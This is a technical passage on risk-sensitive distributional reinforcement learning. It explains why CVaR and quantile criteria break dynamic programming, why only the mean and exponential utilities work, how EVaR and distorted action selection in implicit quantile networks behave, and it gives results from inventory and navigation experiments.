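For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 5 and then chooses between a sure 4 and a fair gamble between 0 and 6. The sure 4 has the higher mean (4 against 3), and the gamble has the higher second moment (18 against 16). Putting the higher mean and the higher second moment into the recursion gives 25 + 2 · 5 · 4 + 18 = 83, a score that no policy attains. The sure 4 gives 81 and the gamble gives 73, so choosing by the second moment of the future return alone picks the wrong action.

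Discounting can cause a similar reversal. It does not change the ranking of actions under the square root or CVaR, because multiplying every return by γ multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Under the entropic risk measure, past reward does not change the ranking, but discounting can. At λ = −1, a sure return of 1 scores 1 and a fair gamble between 0 and 4 scores 0.68. When both are discounted by ½, the sure return scores 0.50 and the gamble scores 0.57, so the gamble ranks higher.

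### When other branches change the best action

CVaR meets the condition on past reward, because adding a fixed amount to the return adds the same amount to its CVaR. But CVaR fails when the agent's choice is only one of several possible events.

Suppose a fair coin flip sends the agent down one of two branches. In one, the agent receives 20 and the episode ends. In the other, it chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.5, the average of the worst half of outcomes.

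An agent that has reached the choice and looks only ahead will take the 1. The worst half of the gamble is the outcome 0, so the scores are 1 and 0. From the start of the episode, the comparison comes out the other way:

- If the agent plans to take the 1, the total is 1 or 20 with equal probability. The worst half is the outcome 1, and CVaR is 1.
- If it plans to gamble, the total is 0 with probability ¼, 10 with probability ¼ and 20 with probability ½. The worst half now consists of the 0 and the 10, and CVaR is 5.

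The worst half of all outcomes is the branch without the 20, so CVaR at 0.5 for the whole episode is the average return in that branch, which is 1 for the sure option and 5 for the gamble. More generally, if the agent reaches the choice with probability p, where p is at least ½, CVaR from the start is 1 for the sure option and 10(1 − p) for the gamble. The gamble is better whenever p is below 0.9, so a 15% chance of having received 20 instead is enough to reverse the choice. The best action for the original objective therefore depends on how likely the 20 was, even though the agent can no longer receive it when it chooses.

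The payment in the first branch matters too. If the agent lost 20 there instead of receiving 20, that loss would make up the whole of the worst half, and CVaR would be −20 whatever the agent chose in the other branch.

Quantiles have the same defect. In an example from Marthe, an agent judges its options by the lower quartile of the return. With probability ⅓ it faces a choice between a sure ½ and a fair gamble between 0 and 1, and otherwise it receives 1. When the agent reaches the choice, the sure option scores ½ and the gamble scores 0. Judged from the start, the sure option still scores ½ but the gamble scores 1, because the probability of ending with 0 is only ⅙, which is less than ¼.

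An expected utility never fails in this way because, as Ávila Pires and colleagues note, the expected utility of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected utilities. Of the two main examples, the square root therefore breaks only the condition on past reward, while CVaR breaks only the condition on mixing. Recording past reward does not by itself solve the coin example, because the agent always reaches the choice with no past reward and still compares 1 against 0.

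The coin example also shows time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start is no longer best by the same measure once the agent reaches the choice. Many researchers who work with risk measures rule this out by definition. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines a measure as time-consistent if, when two plans have the same cost now and one is no riskier from the next stage on, that plan is also no riskier today. This is monotonicity again, stated for costs. CVaR of the whole return does not satisfy it. If the designer wants the best CVaR from the start, the agent should keep to its plan and gamble, even though CVaR recalculated at the choice favours the 1.

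### Why more accurate distributions do not help

The agent made these mistakes even though it knew the exact return distribution of both actions in every example. Adding quantiles or data would reduce the errors of approximate evaluation, but the agent in the coin example would still score 1 instead of 5.

The backward procedure keeps the sure 1 and discards the gamble when it reaches the choice. Once it gets back to the coin toss, it can therefore mix only the sure 1 with the 20. The gamble would now be the better one to mix in, but later calculations cannot recover it.

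Marthe proves that this is a general problem. If mixing with some third distribution reverses a criterion's ranking of two others, the procedure chooses wrongly in a process shaped like the coin example, with those three distributions in place of the sure 1, the gamble and the 20. If a past reward can reverse the criterion's ranking, the procedure chooses wrongly in a process with one sure reward followed by one choice. The procedure can therefore work in every decision process only if neither mixing nor a past reward can reverse the criterion's rankings. Without discounting, the average and the exponential utilities are the only criteria that meet both conditions and vary continuously with the distribution.

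The procedure can fail even when it starts from an optimal answer. A table could list, for each starting state, the return distribution of the best policy from there. In the coin example, the entry for the start is the mixture of 0, 10 and 20, with a CVaR of 5, and the entry for the choice is the sure 1. An agent that acts greedily on this table still takes the 1 when it reaches the choice, so its policy has a CVaR of 1 from the start. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a process with this failure exists for every criterion whose ranking of distributions mixing can reverse.

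The distributions alone settle the choice only when one action's return is at least as high as the other's at every quantile. This ordering holds after any past reward and any mixing, and every increasing utility and distortion risk measure ranks that action at least as high as the other. But this rarely happens in the choices for which people want a risk criterion. For example, a sure 4 is better than the gamble between 0 and 10 at low quantiles and worse at high ones, so neither distribution is better at every quantile. As Marthe puts it, there is no canonical notion of an optimal distribution, so someone has to supply a criterion that meets the conditions.

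Processes that never end add the requirement about the remote future, and here too a criterion can fail even when the agent knows everything. In another example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, the agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait a step for no reward and face the same choice again. The objective is the probability that the discounted return is above 0. Collecting at once achieves a probability of 1, and so does waiting once and then collecting, because the return is smaller but still positive. The two actions therefore tie under the greedy rule, and an agent that follows the rule at every step may wait forever and collect nothing. Maximizing the average avoids this problem because each delay multiplies the expected return by γ.

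### The average has a stable value but not a stable distribution

The mean meets every condition, so an agent can safely choose actions by their means while it learns full distributions. Bellemare and colleagues analysed the control operator for this case. In each state, it selects the action whose estimated distribution has the highest mean and performs an ordinary distributional backup with that action. They proved that applying the operator to two sets of estimates shrinks the largest difference between their means by at least a factor of γ. The means therefore converge to the optimal values as fast as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

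Applying the Bellman optimality operator can increase the error in the estimated return distributions even while it reduces the error in their means. In one example, a first state leads without reward to a second, which offers two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so it has the higher mean, 0.01. Suppose every estimate is correct except the one for the risky action, which puts both outcomes 0.02 too low. The estimated mean is then −0.01, so the operator selects the safe action and assigns the first state a certain return of 0. The true return there is 1.01 or −0.99. The largest error in the means has fallen from 0.02 to 0.01, but the largest error in the distributions, measured by Wasserstein distance, has risen from 0.02 to 1.

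Here the error lasts for only one backup, because that backup also corrects the estimate for the risky action, and the next one selects it. If there are finitely many states and actions and each state has a single best action, the means eventually become accurate enough that the selected actions stop changing. The operator then evaluates a fixed policy, and the distributions converge.

This safeguard fails when actions tie, as they do when ε = 0 and both have a mean of 0. Bellemare and colleagues consider a tie-breaking rule that selects the risky action when the current estimate at the first state is a certain return of 0, and the safe action otherwise. The estimate then alternates forever between a certain 0 and an even chance of −1 or 1. Its mean stays at 0, but its CVaR at α = 0.5 alternates between 0 and −1.

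That rule is contrived, but ties cause problems even without it. In the workshop, gentle and hard running both have a mean return of 11 when γ = 6/11. Gentle running returns 11 for certain, while hard running returns 8 with probability one half. Suppose the owner applies the control operator, starting with the correct guess of 0 for a broken machine. If the initial guess for a working machine is also 0, the mean approaches 11 from below, and hard running has the higher mean at every backup. If the initial guess is 20, the mean approaches 11 from above, and gentle running has the higher mean at every backup. The mean converges to 11 in both cases, but the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 8 in the first and 11 in the second, so the learned risk depends on an arbitrary starting guess.

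A tiny change in the problem has a similar effect. Hard running is the unique best policy when γ is just below 6/11, and gentle running is the unique best policy when γ is just above it. The optimal average return changes continuously as γ passes this point, but the return distribution of the optimal policy jumps.

In general, Bellemare and colleagues could prove only that the distributions approach the set of return distributions of all sequences of mean-optimal policies. At γ = 6/11, that set includes the return distribution of running gently three times and hard afterwards, so the distributions may come close to one that no stationary policy produces. Breaking ties by a fixed order of preference among the optimal policies guarantees a unique fixed point, but they also show that a fixed point alone does not guarantee convergence. They left open whether such instability arises in practice.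 Ávila Pires and colleagues still give the same warning for distributional methods with other objectives, and point to an example in the 2023 textbook by Bellemare and colleagues.

If only the average matters, this does no harm, because every policy in the set is optimal. Judging risk from the learned distribution is harder, since it may describe any of the tied policies. Breaking ties by CVaR can also fail, because mixing with other outcomes can reverse which option has the better CVaR. Of the two distributions with equal means compared earlier, the even chance of −1 or 1 has a better CVaR at α = 0.1 than the 10% chance of −3 with a 90% chance of ⅓. But if the agent faces this choice only one time in five and otherwise receives more than 1, the CVaRs from the start are −1 and −0.33, so the agent should choose the second option.

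## Which objectives can be optimised from the state alone

The backward procedure described above keeps, for each state and step, only the return distribution of the action with the best score. Marthe and colleagues proved in 2023 that, with a fixed horizon and no discounting, the average and the exponential utilities are the only continuous objectives for which this procedure finds an optimal policy in every decision process. An objective is continuous if a small change in the return distribution, measured by 1-Wasserstein distance, changes the score only slightly. Objectives that rank all distributions in the same order count as one, so the entropic risk measure is covered by the exponential utility it is based on.

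Objectives that the theorem excludes in general can still be optimised correctly in some processes. CVaR, for example, is optimised correctly in a process with a single decision at the start, because no past reward or other branch can interfere. The theorem also does not rule out methods that enlarge the state, for instance with the reward collected so far.

### How the proof narrows the field

The proof starts from the two conditions that the previous section showed to be necessary, independence (about chance branches) and translation (about past reward).

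By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, any objective that satisfies both independence and continuity ranks returns by E[u(G)] for some continuous function u. This rules out CVaR and every other distortion risk measure except the mean, but it still allows u to be the square root.

Translation eliminates the rest. Let φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good as a fair gamble between 0 and h. The two must remain equally good after any past reward c, so for every c and h

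u(c + φ(h)) = ½u(c) + ½u(c + h)

Differentiating twice with respect to h gives

φ″(h)u′(c + φ(h)) + φ′(h)²u″(c + φ(h)) = ½u″(c + h)

Now set h = 0. A gamble between 0 and 0 is worth 0, so φ(0) = 0, and the first derivative of the original equation gives φ′(0) = ½. What remains is

u″(c) = 4φ″(0) · u′(c)

The number λ = 4φ″(0) is the same for every c. If λ = 0, u is a straight line and the objective is the average. Otherwise u is an exponential utility, u(c) = a · exp(λc) + b for some constants a and b.

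The derivation assumes, without loss of generality, that u has two derivatives. Averaging u over a small window around each c produces a smooth function that satisfies the same equation with the same φ.

In economic terms, the last step requires risk aversion to be the same at every level of wealth, which rules out square-root utility.

Requiring continuity rules out the worst possible return, even though it meets both conditions. An outcome with a tiny probability can change it completely. Quantiles are also discontinuous, but the procedure does not work for them because they do not satisfy independence.

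### Why exponential utilities work

With an exponential utility, a past reward c multiplies the expected utility of every action by the same positive factor, exp(λc), so it cannot change which action is best. For example, with utility −exp(−0.1G), a sure 4 is better than a fair gamble between 0 and 10, whatever the past reward.

| Already collected | Expected utility of taking the 4 | Expected utility of gambling | What the gamble is worth |
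|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.670 | −0.684 | 3.80 |
| 10 | −0.247 | −0.252 | 3.80 |

The second row of utilities is the first multiplied by exp(−1). The agent takes the 4 in both cases, and would after any other past reward. If λ were between about −0.082 and 0, it would gamble instead, whatever the past reward.

For control, one number per state is then enough. Howard and Matheson published the recursion in 1972. Write U_λ for the entropic risk measure, R_h for the reward at step h, and Q_h(x, a) for the best achievable entropic score from step h on after taking action a in state x. Then

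Q_h(x, a) = U_λ(R_h(x, a)) + (1/λ) log Σₓ′ p(x′ | x, a) exp(λ maxₐ′ Q_{h+1}(x′, a′))

with Q_{H+1} = 0 after the last step. This form assumes that the reward and the next state are independent given the state and action. If they are not, the reward has to go inside the exponential. In the example, the first reward was itself a fair gamble between 0 and 10, worth 3.80, and the choice that follows is worth 4, so the whole episode is worth 7.80.

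The recursion relies on a condition that Liang and Luo call the tower property in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2024). This property lets one score a return that depends on the next state by replacing the return distribution at each next state with its score, and then scoring the result. CVaR lacks this property, as the earlier example with the lottery and the sure 2 showed. Liang and Luo prove that the tower property implies independence, a weaker requirement that is enough for dynamic programming on whole distributions.

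An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can learn the same numbers by a form of Q-learning, an algorithm that nudges its estimate of Q after every transition. Marthe and colleagues credit the exponential version to Borkar. After a reward r and a move to x′, the agent sets

Q_h(x, a) ← (1/λ) log[(1 − s) exp(λQ_h(x, a)) + s · exp(λ(r + maxₐ′ Q_{h+1}(x′, a′)))]

where s is a step size between 0 and 1. (Their pseudocode prints Q_h at the next state, where the recursion needs Q_{h+1}.) The formula looks awkward only because of the logarithm. If the agent stores exp(λQ) instead of Q, the update is an ordinary running average. Marthe and colleagues refer to Borkar's papers for the convergence proofs, but Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, describe Borkar's 2002 algorithm as one for long-run average reward, which is a different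 objective.

The running average can converge slowly. At λ = −1, a return 20 lower than another gets about 485 million times as much weight, so a few rare bad episodes can determine the estimate.

### Whether a learned distribution still helps

None of this uses a return distribution. Marthe and colleagues conclude that distributional dynamic programming can exactly optimise only those objectives that ordinary dynamic programming already handles. They suggest that the practical successes of distributional learning have other causes, such as more stable training of neural networks.

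Liang and Luo make the best case for distributions here, and it concerns exploration. An agent learning from scratch has to try actions whose value it does not yet know. The usual way to encourage this is optimism, which means acting as if uncertain actions were as good as the data allow. Liang and Luo apply optimism to the return distribution by moving some probability from the lowest outcomes to the highest possible one. They move less probability as the agent tries an action more often.

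They measure performance by regret, the gap between the best achievable entropic score and the score of the agent's current policy, added up over K episodes. With S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithms' regret is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

((exp(|λ|H) − 1)/|λ|) · H · √(S²AK)

This equals the best earlier bound, which Fei and colleagues proved in 2021 for RSVI2, an algorithm that stores no distributions, so using distributions did not improve the guarantee.

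The distributional algorithms did seem to help in an experiment by Liang and Luo. The task had five steps, five actions and λ = −1.1. One action almost always led to a reward of 0.4, while the others led to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise. A fair gamble between 0 and 1 is worth 0.37 at this λ, so the safe action is slightly better, though its average reward is lower. Over 10,000 episodes, all of the distributional algorithms had regret at or below that of RSVI2, and one of them, RODI-MB, had the lowest.

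But Liang and Luo also prove that RODI-MB is equivalent to an algorithm that stores a single number for each state and action. Given the same history, the two produce the same policy. Storing distributions therefore cannot explain RODI-MB's advantage over RSVI2. The advantage comes from a tighter form of optimism, because RSVI2 adds a bonus sized for the worst case, while RODI-MB uses the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data.

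Another of Liang and Luo's algorithms keeps exact distributions, whose number of outcomes can grow exponentially with the horizon. To avoid this, they replace each distribution with one that has only two outcomes, 0 and the highest possible return, and choose the probabilities so that the exponential utility stays the same. Since the two outcomes are fixed in advance, a single probability describes the whole distribution. Thinking in distributions may well have helped Liang and Luo find these algorithms, but the efficient ones do not need to learn distributions.

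The exponential factor in the bound becomes large when risk preferences are strong. At |λ| = 1.1 and H = 5, (exp(|λ|H) − 1)/|λ| is about 222, whereas it approaches 5 as λ goes to 0. Liang and Luo prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable for risk-seeking agents, because every algorithm has regret of at least order ((exp(λH/6) − 1)/λ) · √(SAHK) on some process. They leave open whether the same holds for risk-averse agents (λ < 0). They recommend keeping |λ| near 1/H, where the factor is about 1.7 times its risk-neutral value.

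### What discounting breaks, and how to repair it

With discounting, the best action under a fixed λ can change, as the earlier example at λ = −1 showed. Hau and colleagues trace the problem to scaling. Multiplying a return by γ does not multiply its entropic score by γ, unless λ changes as well:

U_λ(γG) = γ · U_{λγ}(G)

The repair is to let λ shrink to λγᵗ at step t, as in the evaluation of a fixed policy. If W_t(x) is the best entropic score from state x at step t, computed with that parameter, then

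W_t(x) = maxₐ { r(x, a) + (1/(λγᵗ)) log Σₓ′ p(x′ | x, a) exp(λγᵗ⁺¹ W_{t+1}(x′)) }

(Marthe and colleagues print the factor as γ to the power −h at step h, which would make the parameter grow.)

Chung and Sobel treated this problem in 1987, in the second part of the paper that also studied contraction. Bäuerle and Rieder point to related work by Jaquette in 1973 and 1976. *Controlled Markov chains with discounted risk-sensitive criteria* (Avila-Godoy, Brau and Fernandez-Gaucherand, 1997) credited Chung and Sobel and others with the results for finite state spaces. Hau and colleagues presented the corresponding equations as new in 2023. They did add a running time, showing that for a process that never ends, they can compute a policy within δ of the best in time proportional to S²A log(1/δ).

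The optimal policy is still Markov, but it need not be stationary. In the workshop example with γ = ½, solving the equation shows that it is best to run the machine hard when the current parameter is between about −0.117 and 0, and gently when it is more negative. An owner who starts with λ = −0.8 has parameters −0.8, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1 in the first four periods, so the best plan is to run the machine gently for three periods and hard from then on. This plan scores 10.03, compared with 10 for always running gently and 8.84 for always running hard.

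The machine is in the same condition in the fourth period as in the first, but a breakdown in the fourth costs only an eighth as much in present value, and an agent with exponential utility is nearly neutral towards small risks.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* that this pattern is general. With finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that becomes stationary after a finite number of steps, and if λ is close enough to 0, it is stationary from the start. The result is older, but they found steps of the original proof hard to verify and supplied another. In the workshop, each doubling of λ adds one gentle period before the switch.

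One can also keep λ fixed and apply the entropic risk measure at every step, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) does. This gives a stationary policy, but the policy optimises a dynamic objective instead of the exponential utility of the return. With λ fixed at −0.8, the workshop owner would always run the machine gently.

Another option is to drop discounting. In *Optimality of Stationary Policies in Risk-Averse Total-Reward MDPs with EVaR*, Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2024) show that stationary policies are optimal for undiscounted total reward if the process is transient (roughly, if it is sure to end eventually). They suggest that total reward may be the better criterion for many risk-averse problems. This seems reasonable where the discount factor only keeps sums finite, but less so where it represents something real, such as interest.

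### The price of exponential utility

Constant aversion to risk is what makes exponential utility tractable, and it is also a strange preference over large stakes. At λ = −0.1, a fair gamble between 0 and M is worth

−10 log(½ + ½exp(−M/10))

A single λ in the entropic objective suits only stakes of roughly similar size. With λ = −0.1, an agent values an even chance of 0 or M at 3.80 when M = 10, which is a plausible degree of caution. But this value never exceeds 6.93, however large M is, so the same agent prefers a sure 7 to an even chance of 0 or a million. Moving λ to −0.001 makes the agent bolder with large prizes, but it then values the gamble between 0 and 10 at 4.99, which shows almost no caution.

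People who want to control risk also tend to think in other terms, such as the chance of missing a target or the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Entropic risk can approximate these. For any target T and any negative λ, exp(λ(G − T)) is at least 1 when the return is at or below T, and it is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least the probability of missing the target:

P(G ≤ T) ≤ E[exp(λ(G − T))]

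This is Chernoff's bound. For each λ, dynamic programming finds the policy that minimises the right-hand side, and one can then pick the λ that gives the smallest bound.

The same idea gives a stand-in for CVaR called entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR:

EVaR_α(G) = sup over λ < 0 of [U_λ(G) − (1/λ) log α]

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, so it is at least as cautious, and sometimes much more so. For the lottery from the first section (0 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ½, 16 with probability ¼), EVaR at α = ½ is 0.91 and CVaR is 2. Unlike the entropic measure with a fixed λ, EVaR scales with the unit of reward.

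EVaR violates independence, yet Hau and colleagues prove that it has an optimal Markov policy. This is consistent with the theorem because maximising EVaR means maximising over both policies and λ, in either order, and for each fixed λ the problem is entropic. The program solves this problem for many values of λ and picks the best one at the start. The agent must then keep that λ, because recalculating EVaR later could favour a different one.

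Solving a separate problem for every λ on a fine grid wastes computation, since neighbouring values usually have the same optimal policy. In 2025, Marthe and colleagues showed that, with a fixed horizon, finitely many policies cover all values of λ, and they gave an algorithm that finds them approximately. From the gaps between the actions' scores at one λ, the algorithm calculates how far λ can move before the best action could change, then moves λ by that amount. Return distributions help because the algorithm can score one stored distribution at many values of λ, and can evaluate the finished policies by the user's actual criterion, such as CVaR, instead of by the bound.

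Marthe and colleagues tested the method on a shop that orders stock for ten periods under random demand. Twenty policies covered the range of λ they searched. The table shows the probability that the return is at or below a target, which they set as a fraction of the best achievable mean.

| Policy | Target ¼ of mean | Target ⅓ of mean | Target ½ of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the average | 0.000111 | 0.000424 | 0.00573 |
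| Best of the 20 entropic policies | 0.0000126 | 0.0000840 | 0.00326 |
| True optimum, using past reward | 0.00000063 | 0.0000082 | 0.00079 |

At the lowest target, the entropic policies' risk is one-ninth of that from maximising the average, but still 20 times that of the true optimum. For CVaR at α = 0.05, the best entropic policy scored 32.54, the policy with the best average scored 31.45, and one that reapplied CVaR at every step scored 30.00. Marthe and colleagues do not report the true optimum for CVaR, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

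They attribute the gap for targets to the shop's large random income in every period. Two shops with the same stock in the same period can be very different distances from the target and should therefore order differently, which no Markov policy allows. They report that the gap can become insignificant in tasks where reward is scarce, such as reaching a goal beside a cliff.

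## Choosing actions by a distorted return distribution

CVaR and most other distortion risk measures don't meet the conditions under which an agent can safely pick the best-scoring action in each state. Many risk-sensitive agents still use these measures to score each action's future return distribution, then take the action with the best score. This practice, called distorted action selection, is easy to implement because an agent that already learns return distributions needs only a few changed lines of code.

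### Implicit quantile networks

The usual form of this practice comes from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018). The quantile algorithm described earlier learns N quantiles at fixed levels, whereas an implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level τ as an extra input. Given a state x, an action a and any τ between 0 and 1, it outputs an estimate Z_τ(x, a) of the τ-quantile of the return.

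After a reward r and a move to x′, training goes as follows:

1. Draw several levels τ for the current estimate and several levels τ′ for the target, all uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Choose an action a′ for the next state.
3. For every pair of levels, compute the error r + γZ_τ′(x′, a′) − Z_τ(x, a).
4. Adjust the network by quantile regression, so that each Z_τ moves towards the τ-quantile of the targets.

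Eight levels of each kind gave most of the benefit in tests on six Atari games. To act, the agent then does the following:

1. Draw K levels uniformly between 0 and 1. Dabney and colleagues used 32.
2. Distort each level. For CVaR at level α, multiply it by α.
3. For each action, average the network's outputs at the distorted levels.
4. Take the action with the highest average.

Without the second step, the average estimates the mean return. With α = 0.1, all 32 levels fall in the worst tenth of outcomes, so the average estimates CVaR.

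To estimate CVaR at α = 0.01, an IQN agent can draw any number of levels below 0.01, whereas a fixed grid of 200 quantiles has only two in that range. But with eight uniform levels per transition, only about one transition in 13 trains the network at any level below 0.01, so its outputs in the far tail depend heavily on how it extrapolates from higher levels.

### Two ways to write the same distortion

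A distortion can be described by a weighting function g (written β earlier), whose slope gives the weight of each quantile, or by the inverse of g, written s, which gives the quantiles to sample. For CVaR, g(τ) = min(τ/α, 1) and s(τ) = ατ.

Swapping the two functions gives wrong scores. For the earlier lottery (0, 4 or 16 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and a mean of 6), sampling at levels ½τ gives the correct CVaR at α = ½, which is 2. Sampling at levels min(2τ, 1) gives 11, because more than half of the draws land on the best outcome. The opposite mistake, weighting quantiles by the slope of ½τ, gives 3, which is half the mean. Every other action would also score half its mean, so the agent would rank actions exactly as a risk-neutral agent does.

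Published formulas can lead readers into both mistakes. Dabney and colleagues define their score by sampling, and their algorithm samples correctly, but they equate the score with an integral that is correct only for the inverse function. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the right sampling rule for CVaR, with levels drawn between 0 and α, but the survey's general formula evaluates the slope of the distortion at 1 − τ. With min(τ/α, 1) as the distortion, that formula averages the best fraction α of outcomes instead of the worst. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DSAC*, start from the weighting function and invert it explicitly before sampling.

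Besides CVaR, Dabney and colleagues used three families of distortion, two of which have simple forms in both conventions. Those two are risk-averse when η is negative. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Distortion | Level to sample, s(τ) | Weighting function, g(τ) | Score of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α | ατ | min(τ/α, 1) | 2 at α = ½ |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − η) | 2.81 at η = −0.75 |
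| Power, η < 0 | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1 + \|η\|)) | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1 + \|η\|) | 3 at η = −1 |

The Wang distortion, which comes from insurance pricing, gives every quantile some weight. For a Gaussian return, the distorted expectation is the mean plus η standard deviations. The sign of η depends on the convention. Ma, Chen and colleagues use the formula with +η as a weighting function, so their risk-averse setting of 0.75 corresponds to −0.75 in Dabney and colleagues' sampling formula. Using 0.75 in the sampling formula would value the lottery at 10.05 instead of 2.81. At η = −1, the power distortion has the earlier weighting function 2τ − τ², and at η = −2 it gives the average of the worst of three independent draws. For positive η, the level to sample is τ^(1/(1 + η)), which favours the best draws.

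The third family, cumulative probability weighting, comes from psychology:

τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η)

When used as a weighting function with η = 0.71, this function approximates how people weigh probabilities, giving too much weight to extreme outcomes. Ma, Chen and colleagues use it this way, which gives the worst 5% of outcomes 10.6% of the weight. Dabney and colleagues use the same formula to choose which levels to sample, which gives the worst 5% only 1.6% of the weight. They note that the distortion reduces the influence of the tails. The lottery scores 7.16 with the first method and 4.81 with the second, on opposite sides of its mean. The two papers' results for "CPW(0.71)" therefore concern nearly opposite attitudes to extreme outcomes.

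### Three procedures under one name

Algorithms that choose actions by a distorted return distribution can apply the distortion at different points, and this changes what the learned distributions mean. Papers often describe these algorithms as a single method.

**Distorting only when acting.** The agent chooses a′ in the learning target by its mean return, as a risk-neutral agent would, and applies the distortion only when it acts. The same trained network can therefore be used at every level of caution. But the network's distributions describe the returns from taking an action now and maximising the mean return afterwards, whereas the agent will keep applying the distortion to its later choices.

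In the workshop with γ = ½, the policy that maximises the average return always runs the machine hard. At α = ½, running it gently once and hard afterwards has a CVaR of 9, compared with 8 for running it hard throughout, so the owner runs it gently. The comparison gives the same result in every later period. The owner therefore never runs the machine hard and earns a certain return of 10, which the learned distributions do not contain.

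The agent can also use the distorted score to pick the next action a′ in the learning target. It then backs up the whole return distribution of a′, sampled uniformly, so the distortion affects the choice of a′ but not the distribution that goes into the target. A dynamic risk measure would instead back up the risk-adjusted score. Dabney and colleagues used this procedure of distorting only the choice of a′ in 2018. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) does the same with a score that mixes the mean with a tail measure such as VaR or CVaR.

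If learning settles, the distributions now describe the policy that the agent follows. In the workshop at α = ½, the estimate for gentle running becomes 10 with certainty. But learning may not settle. At α = 0.85, if the owner will run the machine gently from the next period on, running it hard now scores 10.06, against 10 for running it gently. If the owner will run it hard from the next period on, running it gently now scores 9.94, against 9.88 for running it hard. Whichever action the learner chooses for later periods, the other scores higher now, so its choice keeps changing. Dabney and colleagues listed convergence for risk-sensitive policies as an open question, and Théate and Ernst offer no theoretical guarantee.

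**Training an actor against a distorted critic.** When actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's motors, an agent cannot compare them one by one. Actor-critic methods use one network, the critic, to estimate the return distribution of the current policy, and another, the actor, to output actions. Training adjusts the actor's parameters to raise a score computed from the distorted return distribution. In an early example, *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the critic generates sample returns and the actor follows the gradient of their CVaR.

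Ma, Chen and colleagues' distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random. Its critic learns separate quantiles for the rewards and for the randomness bonus, so that the risk measure applies only to the rewards. The actor maximises the risk measure of the future return plus the bonus, averaged over states drawn from a store of past experience. The proof that each update improves the policy covers only the risk-neutral version, in which the actor uses the mean.

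Several methods apply the idea offline, learning from a fixed set of recorded data without trying anything new. The critic can then overrate actions missing from the data. The actor in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) imitates the recorded behaviour and learns a correction to it, which keeps its actions close to the data while it maximises a distorted score. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani instead lower the predicted quantiles of unfamiliar actions in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and prove that for finite processes the lowered quantiles are lower bounds on the true ones. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) reports only a few offline methods of this kind, most of them built on a distorted critic.

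Engineers continue to adopt distorted critics. *Every minute counts* (2026) trains a wind farm controller on the CVaR of a quantile critic. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) makes the risk parameter an input to the policy, so an operator can adjust a robot's caution after training.

A distributional critic does not by itself make an agent risk-sensitive. *FastDSAC* (2026) builds on a different algorithm, also called DSAC, which has a Gaussian critic and trains its actor on the mean return. In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) learn a detailed return distribution and use its variance to decide which transitions to train on more. They report an average success rate 1.3 times that of earlier methods, which measures ordinary performance rather than risk sensitivity.

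### What people claim for it

Dabney and colleagues justified their rule with Yaari's 1987 theory of choice. Yaari replaced the independence axiom with one about combining outcomes rather than probabilities, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the new axioms ranks lotteries by a distorted average. The theorem covers a single choice between lotteries, but Dabney and colleagues applied the rule in every state. They claimed only that this gives a larger class of risk-sensitive policies.

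Later authors have made stronger claims. Ma, Chen and colleagues say their framework is "capable of optimizing the majority of conventional risk metrics". Rawat writes that sampling levels between 0 and α "yields a CVaR-optimal policy", and that other sampling distributions yield "policies that maximize the distortion risk measure". In a footnote to the same survey, Rawat adds that dynamic programming with a risk measure requires a measure that can be split into single-period evaluations, which CVaR of the whole return cannot.

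If these claims are about whole episodes, one can test them by training the agent, running many episodes, and calculating the CVaR of their total returns. Average scores and failure rates are useful, but an agent can improve both without coming close to the best CVaR.

### Average scores and failure rates

In the first tests, in 2018, Dabney and colleagues trained IQN agents with different distortions on six Atari games and reported average scores. Two risk-averse distortions clearly beat the risk-neutral agent on Asterix and Assault. The more cautious of the two, CVaR at 0.1, scored somewhat lower than the risk-neutral agent on Q*bert and Space Invaders, and a risk-seeking Wang distortion did markedly worse than it on three games. The researchers suggested that caution may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which tends to bring more points. The distortion would then be a training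 aid for maximising the average score. Their better-known results on 57 games came from the risk-neutral agent.

Researchers usually evaluate navigation by counting successes and collisions. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated boat that must avoid obstacles among currents it cannot observe. They trained IQN without distortion and distorted the return distribution only when choosing actions. They tested the boat on three sets of 50 random layouts per difficulty level.

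| CVaR level when acting | Success, easy layouts | Success, hard layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% |

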